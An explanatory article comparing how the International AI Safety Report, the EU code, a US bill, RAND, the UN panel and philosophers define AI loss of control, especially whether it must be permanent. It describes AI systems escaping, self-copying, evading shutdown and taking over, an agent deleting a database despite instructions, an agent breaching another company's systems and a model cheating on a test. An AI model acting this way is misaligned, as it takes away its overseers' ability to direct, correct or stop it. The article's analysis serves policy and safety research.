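# Permanence and Reversibility in Definitions of AI Loss of Control

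## What loss of control means, and what official definitions say about regaining it

In AI safety and AI policy, loss of control means that humans can no longer direct, constrain or stop one or more AI systems. Panels of scientists, the European Union and members of the US Senate have all written definitions since 2024. These definitions overlap considerably but differ on whether the loss must be permanent.

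Every definition discussed below counts it as loss of control if AI systems take power over human institutions and keep it. Suppose instead that an AI agent (a system that makes plans and carries them out on a computer with little human help) gets out of its test environment, and engineers stop it the same day. Whether this is loss of control depends on whether the definition has a permanence condition, the requirement that humans cannot regain control, or can regain it only at extreme cost. A definition without the condition can count the escape as a recoverable loss, meaning a loss of control that people reversed, while a definition with it treats the escape as a security incident, perhaps an alarming one, and reserves the term "loss of control" for much worse events.

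The choice matters in practice because the term has entered law. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, list three examples. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies must assess and mitigate the risk of loss of control. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of loss of control. California's Senate Bill 53 includes it among the incidents that developers must report. An official estimating the likelihood of loss of control will get very different answers depending on whether the term covers escapes that last an afternoon or only permanent takeovers.

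### Active and passive loss

Much of the vocabulary comes from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition of a scientific assessment that governments set up after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the assessment, which covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents. An AI system is misaligned when it tends to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values. Most discussions of loss of control centre on misalignment, but a person with access to a capable enough system could also cause loss of control by ordering it to resist all interference and ignore any later request, including that person's own.

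In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. In passive loss of control, people give up control by handing important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast to oversee properly, or they stop checking because they trust the results and nobody requires them to check. The worry about passive loss draws partly on research into automation bias, people's tendency to go along with what an automated system recommends. Competition adds to the worry, since a company or government that delegates less may fall behind one that delegates more.

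Regaining control means something different after an active loss than after a passive one. After an active loss, people have to find, outwit or overpower a system that is in their way. After a passive loss, there may be no such obstacle. The off switch works, but using it would stop services that everyone has come to depend on. A definition based on whether recovery is possible will therefore tend to miss passive losses, while one based on how much people would lose by regaining control is more likely to include them.

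### The Report's wording, 2024 to 2026

The Report first appeared in May 2024 as an interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). It describes loss of control scenarios as possible futures in which society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" some advanced general-purpose AI agents, even if it becomes clear that the agents are causing harm. This wording doesn't address regaining control, but it does involve time, because people have to be able to see the harm and still be unable to stop it. A loss of control that lasted months before people reversed it would fit well enough, but an agent that escaped in the morning and that engineers shut down in the afternoon hardly would, because society could constrain it as soon as anyone tried.

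Another sentence in the same section treats permanence as separate from loss of control. It says that an "irreversible loss of control" of some AI systems "is not necessarily catastrophic". The comparison is with computer viruses, which have long spread in large numbers, and nearly irreversibly, without bringing down the internet. The word "irreversible" would be redundant if every loss of control were irreversible by definition.

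The January 2025 edition added the missing condition, defining a loss of control scenario as one in which general-purpose AI systems are no longer under anyone's control and there is "no clear path to regaining control". It repeated the comparison with viruses in almost the same words, but referred to the consequences of loss of control without the adjective, presumably because the definition now covered its meaning.

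That edition also defines control separately, as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt its behaviour if it acts in unwanted ways. Under the two definitions, operators can lack control without being in a loss of control scenario, as long as they have a clear path to regaining it. This would be the case, for example, if they could not halt a system for a day but knew throughout how they would regain that ability, and then did.

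The 2025 clause excludes losses with an obvious remedy. Which other losses it excludes depends on the word "clear", since a path can be unclear because none exists or because nobody has found it yet. Suppose copies of an AI system spread across thousands of rented servers, and for a week nobody knows how to locate them all. Then a researcher finds a telltale pattern in their network traffic, and the server companies delete every copy in an evening. During that week there is no clear path to regaining control, but the deletion shows that an easy one existed all along. The event fits the wording as people saw it at the time but not in hindsight, which makes it hard to count past events or forecast future ones.

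The 2025 wording also made two smaller changes. The 2024 wording was about what *society* can constrain, while from 2025 the systems have to be outside *anyone's* control. If a criminal group steals an AI system and directs it successfully, that could be a loss of control under the 2024 wording but is not one under the 2025 wording. The 2025 wording also covers AI systems in general, while the earlier one covered only agents. This makes it easier to include passive losses, in which the system people rely on may only give advice.

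*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, changed the clause again. Its section on loss of control describes systems that operate outside of anyone's control, where regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The test is now how costly it would be to regain control, rather than whether people can see a way to do so. The definition therefore covers losses with a clear but ruinous remedy. If the only way to stop a group of AI systems were to switch off most of the world's data centres for a month, there would be a clear path to regaining control, but the event would still meet the 2026 definition. The change also excludes the week of confusion over the rented servers, because recovery turned out to be cheap. The agent that engineers stop on the day of its escape falls outside both versions.

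Stix and colleagues had pointed to this gap three months earlier, observing that "no clear path" leaves open whether a scenario counts as loss of control if regaining control is extremely difficult and costly but still possible. Their first author, Charlotte Stix, was also a member of the writing group for the 2026 Report. The new clause includes such scenarios in the definition, but it gives no figure for "extremely costly" and no rule on whose costs to include.

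The replacement is also incomplete, because the executive summary and glossary of the 2026 Report keep the 2025 phrase. People can therefore correctly cite the same report for two different tests, either whether there is a visible path to regaining control (the glossary) or how costly regaining it would be (the section).

A further and more important uncertainty is whether a mild, quickly reversed incident counts as loss of control. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that loss of control scenarios vary in severity, extent and speed, and say that their section "focuses on particularly severe scenarios where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible". This focus implies that milder scenarios also count, including one in which an AI system gets away from its operators for a few hours. But the summary box at the head of the section makes the cost of regaining control part of the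 definition, which would exclude that case. The text supports either reading. The Report distinguishes loss of control somewhat more clearly from cases in which today's systems produce outputs that their developers or users did not intend, which it covers in a section on reliability.

The clause about cost does not extend to passive loss either. The 2026 section covers only active loss, and the glossary defines passive loss separately, as the broad adoption of AI undermining human control because people rely on it too much for decisions or other important functions of society. That entry has no condition about regaining control, so the Report, read literally, has a permanence condition for active loss but not for passive loss. This is more likely an accident of drafting than a considered position, but a policymaker who works from the glossary would adopt the same difference.

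The permanence condition also affects which abilities evaluators look for. If a loss counts only when people cannot easily reverse it, an AI system must be able to keep them from easily regaining control. Bengio and colleagues include this ability to evade other actors' attempts to regain control in their list of what a system would need, along with concealment and autonomous planning. They reviewed work published before December 2025 and found little evidence of it. Models could not reliably complete key steps of copying themselves to new hardware, such as passing cloud providers' identity checks. In at least one laboratory study, however, a model did copy to new servers what researchers had presented to it as its own code and weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Report's conclusion that the systems of the time could not cause loss of control rests on this demanding list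 of abilities. Without the permanence condition, the list would be shorter, and the conclusion would need a separate argument.

### Definitions with and without the condition

Definitions outside the Report vary too. Stix and colleagues compared definitions from the literature and found no consensus, including on whether control can be regained. Writers also differ on how capable the AI must be. Some mean superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". There is also disagreement over whether people lose control or oversight.

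Definitions from other industries did not help much, since they differ too. In car safety, loss of control can be a turning motion that takes the vehicle off the driver's intended path. In aviation it can be a departure from the intended flight path, and in the nuclear field it can be either a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source. The car and aviation definitions do not require the loss to be permanent, so a driver who skids and then straightens the car did lose control for a second or two.

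The EU's code of practice is close to this everyday sense. Its definition, as Stix and colleagues quote it, concerns risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It has no clause about harm or about regaining that ability. The word "reliably" also sets a low bar for loss of control, since a model that nearly always follows instructions may still not follow them reliably.

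The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, is broader still. It lists behaviours, any one of which makes a scenario a loss of control. These include acting contrary to instructions or programming, changing safety constraints without authorisation, operating beyond the intended scope, and subverting oversight or shutdown mechanisms. The list ends with a catch-all for otherwise unpredictable behaviour that is harmful to humanity. Lawyers could argue about whether the harm condition applies to the whole list. If it does not, an AI assistant that ignores a formatting instruction would meet the definition.

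Some definitions have a condition about severity where the Report has one about permanence. Somani and colleagues, in a 2025 report on emergency preparedness for the American research institute RAND, define loss of control as situations in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Shanghai in 2025, scientists signed a consensus statement describing AI systems that operate outside of anyone's control and pose "catastrophic and existential risks". The worst imaginable outcomes are both severe and permanent, but less extreme outcomes can be one without the other. An AI system that blacked out a continent for two days before engineers shut it down would satisfy the RAND definition, but probably not the Report's, unless getting control back had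 itself been extremely costly. A swarm of harmless programs that nobody could ever fully remove from the internet would probably satisfy the Report's definition but not RAND's.

The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities from a 2025 international meeting of AI scientists, includes the permanence condition in the Report's 2025 form. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), its successor, kept "no clear path to regaining control" when it was published in July, five months after the Report had begun to move away from the phrase. It applies the phrase to both passive and active loss, and it includes gradual change in which AI systems gain more and more economic, cultural and governmental influence. It also says that experiments on self-copying and on resistance to shutdown are not evidence that current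 systems can cause "full loss of control". If loss of control already means that there is no clear way back, "full" seems redundant unless the document also allows for partial losses, which would not quite fit the permanence condition.

In September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members the UN General Assembly appointed, published a definition with no such condition. Its brief *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or ...". The brief concerns an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face, before people halted it.

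Bengio co-chairs this panel, chairs the Report, and sits on the steering committee in Singapore, so he had a leading part in three texts within eight months. One defines loss of control by how costly it is to regain, another by whether there is a visible path to regaining it, and the third uses neither test. These are committee documents, so the wording may not be his. In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, written under his own name that same September, Bengio (2026) described recent cybersecurity incidents as a "real-world preview" of losing control of AI. This phrase doesn't take a side in the dispute over definitions, since a preview of something may or may not be an instance of it.

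The table lists the wordings by family, then by date, and shows what each implies for an escape that people end the same day.

| Definition | Exact phrase | Condition about regaining control | An escape that ends the same day |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Interim Report*, May 2024 | "can no longer meaningfully constrain" | None, but the inability has to hold even once harm is clear | Probably not a loss of control |
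| *International AI Safety Report*, January 2025 | "no clear path to regaining control" | Yes, about whether a way back is visible | Not a loss of control if the remedy was plain |
| Bengio and colleagues, Report of February 2026 | "either extremely costly or impossible" | Yes, about the cost of recovery | Not a loss of control, unless the phrase only limits what the section discusses |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | "no clear path to regaining control" | Yes | Not a loss of control if the remedy was plain |
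| Bengio and colleagues, Singapore Consensus of July 2026 | "no clear path to regaining control" | Yes, for active and passive loss | Not a loss of control if the remedy was plain |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | None | Can be a loss of control |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms" (one item of a list) | None | A loss of control |
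| RAND, 2025 | "fails to adequately constrain" | None, but the consequences have to be unintended and potentially catastrophic | A loss of control if it could have ended in catastrophe |
| Shanghai statement, 2025 | "posing catastrophic and existential risks" | None, but the danger has to be extreme | Not a loss of control in most cases |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, September 2026 | "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" | None | Can be a loss of control |

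### A deleted database

These definitions can disagree about whether a real and fairly modest accident counts as a loss of control. In 2025 a coding agent wiped an entire production database, the live data a working service depends on, despite explicit instructions to change nothing. Stix and colleagues apply the two definitions that had received the widest consultation to this case. They conclude that it is a loss of control under the EU wording, because the user could not reliably direct the agent. Under the 2025 Report's wording it is not, even on the broadest interpretation, because regaining control was simple.

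The permanence condition is about control, not damage. Even if nobody had ever been able to restore the data, people would still have regained control of the agent at once.

The other definitions divide similarly. The database case clearly fits the first item on the senators' list, behaviour contrary to instructions. It meets RAND's criterion of failed oversight, but the loss of one database is not a potential catastrophe. The 2026 Report would classify it as a reliability problem. Both versions of the Singapore Consensus and the 2024 interim report exclude it, because people had no trouble constraining the agent once they saw what it had done.

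The word "or" makes the EU wording ambiguous, so the verdict on it is less secure than it looks. Stix and colleagues take the loss of reliable direction to be enough by itself. But losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model could also mean losing all three abilities, and the owner of the database could still shut the agent down. The reading by Stix and colleagues seems better for a code meant to make developers deal with trouble early. The stricter reading is also grammatical, though, and it would bring the EU's definition much closer to the Report's. The UN panel's phrase has the same ambiguity, perhaps more sharply, since in ordinary English a person who "cannot direct, constrain or stop" something can do none of those things. However, the word "reliably" in the panel's phrase supports the broader reading. People did stop the agents in the incident the panel studied, but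 the panel found that this one success does not assure that they could stop more capable agents.

On the broader reading of the EU wording, loss of control already happens, and not only in accidents. Stix and colleagues give the example of an AI system that cheats to get a high score on a test, which counts because its user has also failed to direct it reliably. They worry that if people apply the term to events this small, others may see loss of control as a false alarm. But they do not think the Report's wording solves the problem, because it also leaves the range of outcomes vague, and they propose three degrees of loss instead of a single threshold.

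### The Report's account of why experts disagree

Each edition of the Report describes wide disagreement about how likely loss of control is, but the editions explain it somewhat differently. According to the *Interim Report*, the dispute was hard to settle because researchers had no agreed way to assess the likelihood of loss of control or to tell when the relevant capabilities might arrive. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* puts more weight on the evidence, which was mixed and hard to interpret or extrapolate from. The 2026 edition traces the disagreement to differing expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will be inclined to behave, and where and how people will deploy them.

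The descriptions of expert opinion also changed. In 2024, the middle group of experts regarded loss of control as a low-likelihood risk that deserved attention because of its severity. In 2025, the same position was described as a "modest-likelihood" risk. Between the two editions, the permanence condition was added to the definition, which by itself should have made the event less likely. One adjective is weak evidence, but if it does reflect a change of view, experts had become more worried about an event that was now defined more narrowly.

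None of the three explanations includes differences of definition. A caption in the 2025 edition does mention that the field has no standardised terminology for these scenarios, but the edition does not connect this with the spread of opinion. Capabilities, behaviour and deployment are certainly a large part of the disagreement, and they would be all of it if every expert had the Report's own definition in mind. But the experts wrote at different times and for different purposes, and most were not answering a question that used the Report's wording. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works relevant to the subject and found that most did not use the term "loss of control".

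Whether someone considers loss of control plausible can depend on how they define it. According to the 2026 Report, some experts think catastrophic loss of control is implausible because monitoring will identify and prevent dangerous behaviour. Someone with this view could consistently expect AI agents to escape their constraints every month and be caught every time. That person might say loss of control is already happening under the EU's definition but would call it implausible under the Report's, without changing their mind about AI capabilities, behaviour or deployment.

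## What "permanent", "irreversible" and "recoverable" can mean

The official definitions with a permanence condition state it briefly, in phrases such as "no clear path to regaining control" or "extremely costly or impossible". These phrases largely leave open what people would have to get back, how long they could take, how much it could cost and who would have to do it. Two people can agree on every fact about an incident and still disagree on whether the loss was permanent if they answer one of these questions differently. Lawyers and scientists faced the same problem in environmental policy, where statutes and treaties have long referred to irreversible damage, and much of what they worked out also applies to AI.

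### What people get back

Engineers who shut down an escaped AI system regain control of it, but they don't undo what it did. If it cut the power to a hospital and patients died, shutting it down does not bring them back. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this point about air pollution in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). People can clean the air, but if pollution has killed 200 people in a year, cleaning it does not bring them back to life.

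People might want to regain command of the system, repair the harm, or regain the power to get what they want from the world. They can lose that power even while every AI system does as its operators say. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) base their whole account on it in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They complain that people who write about loss of control seldom explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or a set of such states.

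Chin and colleagues' definition concerns control of what people care about, such as a dependable supply of food, while most other definitions concern control of the AI. They give the analogy of a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook, and so stays hungry. On their account, humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Enough disruption can also make people lose control without any AI system gaining it.

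Suppose an AI system wrecks a country's payment network. Engineers shut the AI down within an hour, but shops cannot take payments for a month. There are at least three correct answers to how long the loss lasted, depending on which loss is meant. People lost control of the AI for up to an hour. They lost the ability to buy food for a month, and for part of that time no AI system was out of control in the usual sense. Any deaths from lack of medicine are permanent.

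Stopping the cause may also fail to restore the earlier state. Ecologists call a related effect hysteresis. A lake that pollution has turned murky may stay murky even after pollution falls back to its old level, and clear only if pollution falls much further. Passive loss of control could work this way. A ministry that has let AI systems run its affairs for twenty years can switch them off quickly, but nobody on the staff may know how to do the work.

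### How long it may take

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines irreversibility relative to a timescale. According to the glossary of its sixth assessment, *AR6 WGI Annex VII*, a disturbed state of a system is irreversible on a given timescale if recovery through natural processes takes substantially longer than the timescale of interest. Calling a change irreversible under this definition therefore requires naming a period. For example, the glossary's "Lifetime" entry states that between 15 and 40 per cent of a pulse of carbon dioxide stays in the air for more than 1,000 years. That part of the increase is irreversible for a government planning to the end of the century, but not on a geological timescale.

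The IPCC's previous assessment instead compared recovery time with the time the system took to reach the disturbed state. That test would work badly for AI, because software acts so fast that nearly every recovery by people would be slow in comparison. If an AI system took over a power grid in a minute and engineers needed a day to regain control, recovery would have taken 1,440 times as long as the takeover, yet hardly anyone would call the loss irreversible.

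The IPCC's phrase "natural processes" refers to whether the climate would recover if people left it alone, while permanence conditions for AI concern what people could do to recover. These two questions may have different answers. For example, AI rule might withstand every revolt and still end when the machines wear out.

Researchers often leave the timescale of irreversibility vague. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* reviews 91 articles that make substantial use of these terms. Only about a quarter define them. Slightly more than half give a timescale of decades, centuries or millennia, and 19 per cent give none or an unclear one. Two influential climate studies in the sample distinguish a "political time horizon" of less than a century from an "ethical time horizon" of 1,000 or 10,000 years.

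The same review separates relative from categorical irreversibility. A relatively irreversible change will not reverse within a period that matters to people, though it might later. Nothing could reverse a categorically irreversible change, such as the extinction of a species. The loss of control would be categorically irreversible if AI systems killed everyone, but it might be only relatively irreversible if they ruled over living people, because those people or their descendants could conceivably end that rule. None of the official definitions compared above names a period, so they do not settle how long AI rule would have to last to count as permanent.

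### What it may cost

Every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in one direction. Sunstein gives the example of a couple who go on holiday to Greece in July and can never spend that July anywhere else. Similarly, if an AI agent is out of control for ten minutes on a Tuesday, nobody can go back and control it during those ten minutes. Any act is irreversible if it is described this narrowly, so a permanence condition excludes cases only if it describes the loss more broadly, for example as losing control of the agent rather than losing control of it on that Tuesday.

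Sunstein doubts that even a sensible description gives a clear line between the reversible and the irreversible. People can restore developed land, and even lost forests, if they spend enough, but sometimes restoration is prohibitively expensive or literally impossible. On this view, the useful question is how much it would cost to reverse a change. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* similarly puts "extremely costly" next to "impossible".

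Economists call an investment irreversible to the extent that its cost is sunk, meaning that the investor cannot get the money back. A company that buys computers can resell them, but for less than it paid, so the purchase is partly irreversible. This sense suits passive loss quite well. A government that replaces its tax officials with an AI system can hire officials again later, but it will not recover the redundancy payments or the old officials' decades of experience. Under this definition the loss would be, say, 60 per cent irreversible, which is probably more accurate than classing it as either reversible or irreversible.

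The philosopher Neil Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible", and identifies what each applies to and whether it only describes or also evaluates. In thermodynamics the word is neutral, and practically every real process is irreversible. When a doctor calls an injury irreversible, the patient takes it as bad news. The environmental review found a similar mixture of description and alarm, with warnings in 38 per cent of the 319 articles that used the terms only in passing. Some writers on AI may likewise say "irreversible" mainly to stress that a loss would be grave.

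A loss can be irreversible without being grave. Sunstein gives the example of losing a wisdom tooth, which nobody takes special precautions to prevent. He concludes that, on the ordinary reading, irreversibility makes a serious harm worse but does not turn a minor one into a serious one.

Cost raises two further problems. First, regaining control may involve losses that have no price. Sunstein argues that when people call the loss of a species irreversible, they mean partly that the species was unique and that money is a different kind of thing. (He treats this separately from option value, economists' term for the worth of keeping choices open.) Second, the remedy may itself do irreversible harm. For example, a country that cuts its use of fossil fuels may come to rely more on nuclear power, which has its own lasting risks. If the only way to stop a group of AI systems were to shut down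 data centres that hospitals rely on, patients would die as a result. An official who counted only the repair bills would leave out those deaths and judge the recovery cheap.

### Who has to recover

According to Chin and colleagues, control is always relative to who has it and at what level. In the same situation, one group may be in control while another has lost it, and people can lose control of something minor while keeping control of what matters more to them. For example, if a bank cannot stop its trading agent but the exchange can suspend trading, only the bank has lost control. If the exchange then suspends trading, whether control has been "regained" depends on whose control is meant.

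It matters more whose recovery counts when a loss lasts for decades, because the population changes in that time. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they affect and by whether those people could recover. A risk is endurable if they could recover or find ways to cope, and terminal if it would kill them or cripple their prospects irreversibly. For one person, a life sentence in prison is terminal. Bostrom classes a Nazi-style Reich that lasted for a decade as endurable for humanity, which could eventually recover, though it could be terminal for many individuals and for the groups it persecuted.

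Humans might regain control only after everyone alive when the loss began has died. The loss would then be recoverable for the species but permanent for those people. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term prospects can accept recovery by distant descendants, but a government responsible to its present citizens presumably cannot.

The Report's definition covers only systems outside *anyone's* control, so a loss of control could end without most people regaining any. If AI systems took over a country and one general then found a way to command them, the loss of control would be over by this definition, although everyone else would now be ruled by the general instead of the AI systems.

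### Why nobody can observe permanence

Calling a loss permanent means claiming that it will never end. On the day after an AI takeover, such a loss may look exactly like one that people will reverse in five years. A later recovery would prove the claim false, but the claim would remain unproven however many years passed without one. Extinction is an exception, although nobody would be left to record it.

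Recovery can be hard to observe too. Sunstein's *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) includes cases in which people can act to restore the earlier state, but outsiders may be unable to tell whether it is enough. For example, after an AI system has had free access to a company's network, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the company's engineers have deleted every copy of the system or only the copies they know of.

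Bostrom's definition of existential risk is the best-known definition that relies on permanence. It covers risks whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Such an outcome is an existential catastrophe, and people could survive one, such as a world government that holds back human development forever.

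Bostrom argues that a risk exists if people have some reason to assign a probability to the outcome, even if it later turns out to have been impossible. Some scientists feared that the first atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere. It could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, given what people knew at the time. People can likewise assess the risk of a permanent loss of control today. But if AI systems did take over, nobody could establish that day whether an existential catastrophe had happened or only a long and terrible episode had begun.

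### Expected value instead of permanence

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) test a later version of Bostrom's definition, which also contains the word "permanent", against the case of a totalitarian regime that takes control of the Earth, leaving only a slight chance that humanity will ever escape. If this isn't an existential catastrophe, the term excludes the kind of event that people who worry about existential catastrophes want to prevent. But if it is one and humanity later escapes, the loss of potential wasn't permanent. They attribute the problem to treating the loss of potential as all or nothing, when humanity can also lose most of its potential.

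Their own definition of an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Expected value is the average value of possible futures, weighted by their probability. "Value" means whatever people care about and want in the world.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a free future is worth 100 and a future under the regime is worth 0. If a free future was certain before the regime took over, the expected value was 100. If the takeover leaves a 5 per cent chance of escape, the expected value falls to 0.05 × 100 = 5. This 95 per cent loss is an existential catastrophe on the first day. If an uprising then fails and the last hope of escape disappears, the expected value falls from 5 to 0, which is a second existential catastrophe. If people escape instead, it rises from 5 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a rise an existential eucatastrophe,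 after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. The escape restores the lost expected value, but the takeover was still an existential catastrophe.

The same arithmetic shows how permanence affects the expected loss. Let *p* be the chance of escape and *r* the value of a future under the regime, as a fraction of the value of a free one. The fraction of expected value lost is then (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*). With *p* at 0.9 and *r* at 0, the loss is 10 per cent, which most people would not call a large fraction, though the definition gives no threshold. With no chance of escape but rulers so benign that *r* is 0.8, the loss is 20 per cent. A permanent loss of control to benign rulers can therefore be less of a catastrophe than a loss to bad rulers from which people have a fair chance of recovering. Anyone who uses this definition has to judge how good life under AI rule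 would be, which a plain permanence condition does not require.

The problem of knowing also remains in part. Cotton-Barratt and Ord mean objective probabilities, which are chances that exist whatever anyone believes. If the course of events is already fixed, the objective chance of escape is either 0 or 1, and nobody knows which. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, prefers the probabilities that a person's evidence supports. She would calculate an event's effect by "imaging", which roughly means shifting the probability of each possible world to the most similar world in which the event happens. People could at least attempt that calculation on the day of a takeover.

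Greaves also suggests, without claiming a watertight argument, that a definition in terms of lost potential is equivalent to one in terms of expected value, on the best interpretation of "potential". If she is right, the problem with Bostrom's definition is its requirement that the loss be permanent, not its appeal to potential.

### The point of no return

A permanent loss of control may become unavoidable well before it begins. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that people who plan their work around a date for AI takeover should use the point of no return. He defines this as the day when those trying to reduce the risk can no longer significantly reduce it. It could come years before AI systems hold political power.

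He gives three examples. In the first, a superhuman AI agent is still confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe, and other developers are about to build their own and cannot be convinced of the danger in time. In the second, weaker AI systems spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition prevents any slowdown, while capabilities improve much faster than safety techniques. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but propaganda has made politics so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously.

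In the example of the confined agent, the developers can still switch the agent off, so a definition of loss of control would not cover the situation, with or without a permanence condition. Yet Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return has already passed. The point of no return could also come after the loss of control, for example if AI systems seized power while an organised resistance still had ten years in which it could win.

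Neither event needs to have an exact date. Kokotajlo allows that influence over the future might gradually disappear over several years, and that this may have started already. The point of no return also depends on who is trying to act and what they are able to do. A government that can seize data centres has longer to act than a research group that can only publish warnings. Anyone who claims that it is too late therefore needs to specify for whom and to do what, as Chin and colleagues require for claims about control.

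In terms of expected value, the point of no return comes when the chance of avoiding or escaping AI rule falls close to zero. For the confined agent, almost all the expected value is lost before the takeover starts. Under a strict reading of Cotton-Barratt and Ord, the existential catastrophe would be whatever ended the last good chance of prevention, perhaps a failed negotiation that hardly anyone noticed.

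### Four cases

Suppose AI systems take over the world and rule for 200 years until a revolt overthrows them. The loss outlasts the political time horizon but is short on the ethical one. The people who regain power are descendants, eight generations on, of those who lost it. Bostrom classes even a worldwide dark age as endurable if it passes, so this would presumably be endurable for humanity, although many people would live their whole lives under AI rule. The 2025 Report would count it as a loss of control for as long as nobody could see a way to regain control, and the 2026 Report would do so if the revolt was ruinous.

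On the expected-value definition, the 200 years matter less than the odds, at the start, that the rule would end. If everyone could have known that it would end on schedule, and humanity otherwise had a million good years ahead, then 200 worthless years would remove 0.02 per cent of the total value. If humanity had only 1,000 years ahead, they would remove 20 per cent. But if the revolt had only one chance in twenty of happening, the takeover was an existential catastrophe and the revolt a eucatastrophe. Two identical histories could therefore be classified differently if the odds of a revolt were different.

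In a second case, people lose command of an AI system for one day, and five million die before engineers regain it by cutting a cable. Because they regain command quickly and easily, this would not be a loss of control on the natural reading of both Reports. It would qualify under the 2026 wording only if the cost of regaining control included the harm done in the meantime, which the phrase "extremely costly" does not rule out. The deaths are categorically irreversible, but they may make little difference to humanity's long-term future. Bostrom describes even the world wars as ripples from the perspective of the species as a whole. A definition that covers only permanent loss of humanity's power therefore excludes disasters like this one, and anyone who adopts it needs another term for them.

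If AI rulers give power back of their own accord, the loss of control was not permanent. But humans did not reverse it, and perhaps could not have, so it was not recoverable in the usual sense either. The official definitions do not specify whether to "regain" control means to win it back or simply to have it again, though "no clear path to regaining control" suggests a path that people could take. The IPCC's definition would treat the handover as something like a natural recovery, which happens without human repair. The expected-value definition counts a 30 per cent chance that the rulers would step down the same as a 30 per cent chance that a revolt would succeed.

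It also matters whether the AI systems could take power back. If they could, people would be able to pursue their goals only as long as the systems allowed it. Chin and colleagues require that people be able to achieve their goals *reliably*, and control on these terms probably would not qualify. A stricter test of recovery would require that the AI systems could no longer take power back.

The last case is a loss that humans could reverse but choose not to. For example, everyone might know where a working off switch is, but nobody uses it for 500 years. A strict permanence condition excludes this case because humans could regain control at any time, unless doing so would require extreme sacrifices. A historian who looked only at who made the decisions might see no difference between this case and a permanent loss.

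The reason for the choice seems to matter most. If people understand the arrangement, like it, and would end it if they stopped liking it, then on the account of Chin and colleagues they have probably kept control at the level that matters, because they set themselves the goal of being well governed and are achieving it, even though they have given up control of the details. But the same account also treats being unable to change goals, or to choose them together, as losing control. So if the AI systems have shaped what people want, or if most people want to use the switch but can never agree on what would replace the system, humanity may have lost control even though any one person could press the switch.

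Definitions based on potential and on expected value can give different answers here as well. People with a working off switch keep all their potential, in the everyday sense, but the expected value of their future depends on how likely they are to use the switch. If AI rule is bad and there is a 1 per cent chance that anyone will ever end it, nearly all the expected value is lost. Greaves's suggestion that the two definitions are equivalent can hold only if humanity's "potential" depends on what people are likely to do as well as what they could do.

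## Two schemes that grade losses by how hard they are to reverse

Two schemes sort losses of control into several grades rather than only permanent and recoverable. In Apollo Research's scheme, the grade rises with the amount of harm and the difficulty of interrupting it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) first separates cases where people can regain control from those where they can't, then sorts the recoverable cases by what recovery would take. The two schemes classify a national infrastructure crisis similarly, but they differ greatly on short disasters and on AI rule under which people live comfortably.

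### How Apollo Research built its scale

Stix and colleagues derived their grades from stories and arguments about what could go wrong. They reviewed 130 works and selected scenarios by three criteria. First, the work had to explain in detail how events would lead to an outcome. Second, the outcome had to be a loss of control under at least one of four definitions: those in the EU code of practice, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* and the 2025 Singapore Consensus. Forty scenarios met both criteria. Third, the outcome had to be concrete enough for the researchers to estimate its economic cost, and 12 scenarios met this criterion as well. They come from only eight works, and two of those works supplied six of the 12.

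The scheme has two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the course of harm, which means both stopping the AI system from doing more damage and stopping the harmful process it has already started. If an AI system releases a virus, engineers who delete the system must still stop the virus from spreading. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes as it falls, without standing the fallen ones back up. Persistence therefore doesn't include how hard the damage is to repair, and a loss that was easy to interrupt could still leave a city in ruins for fifty years.

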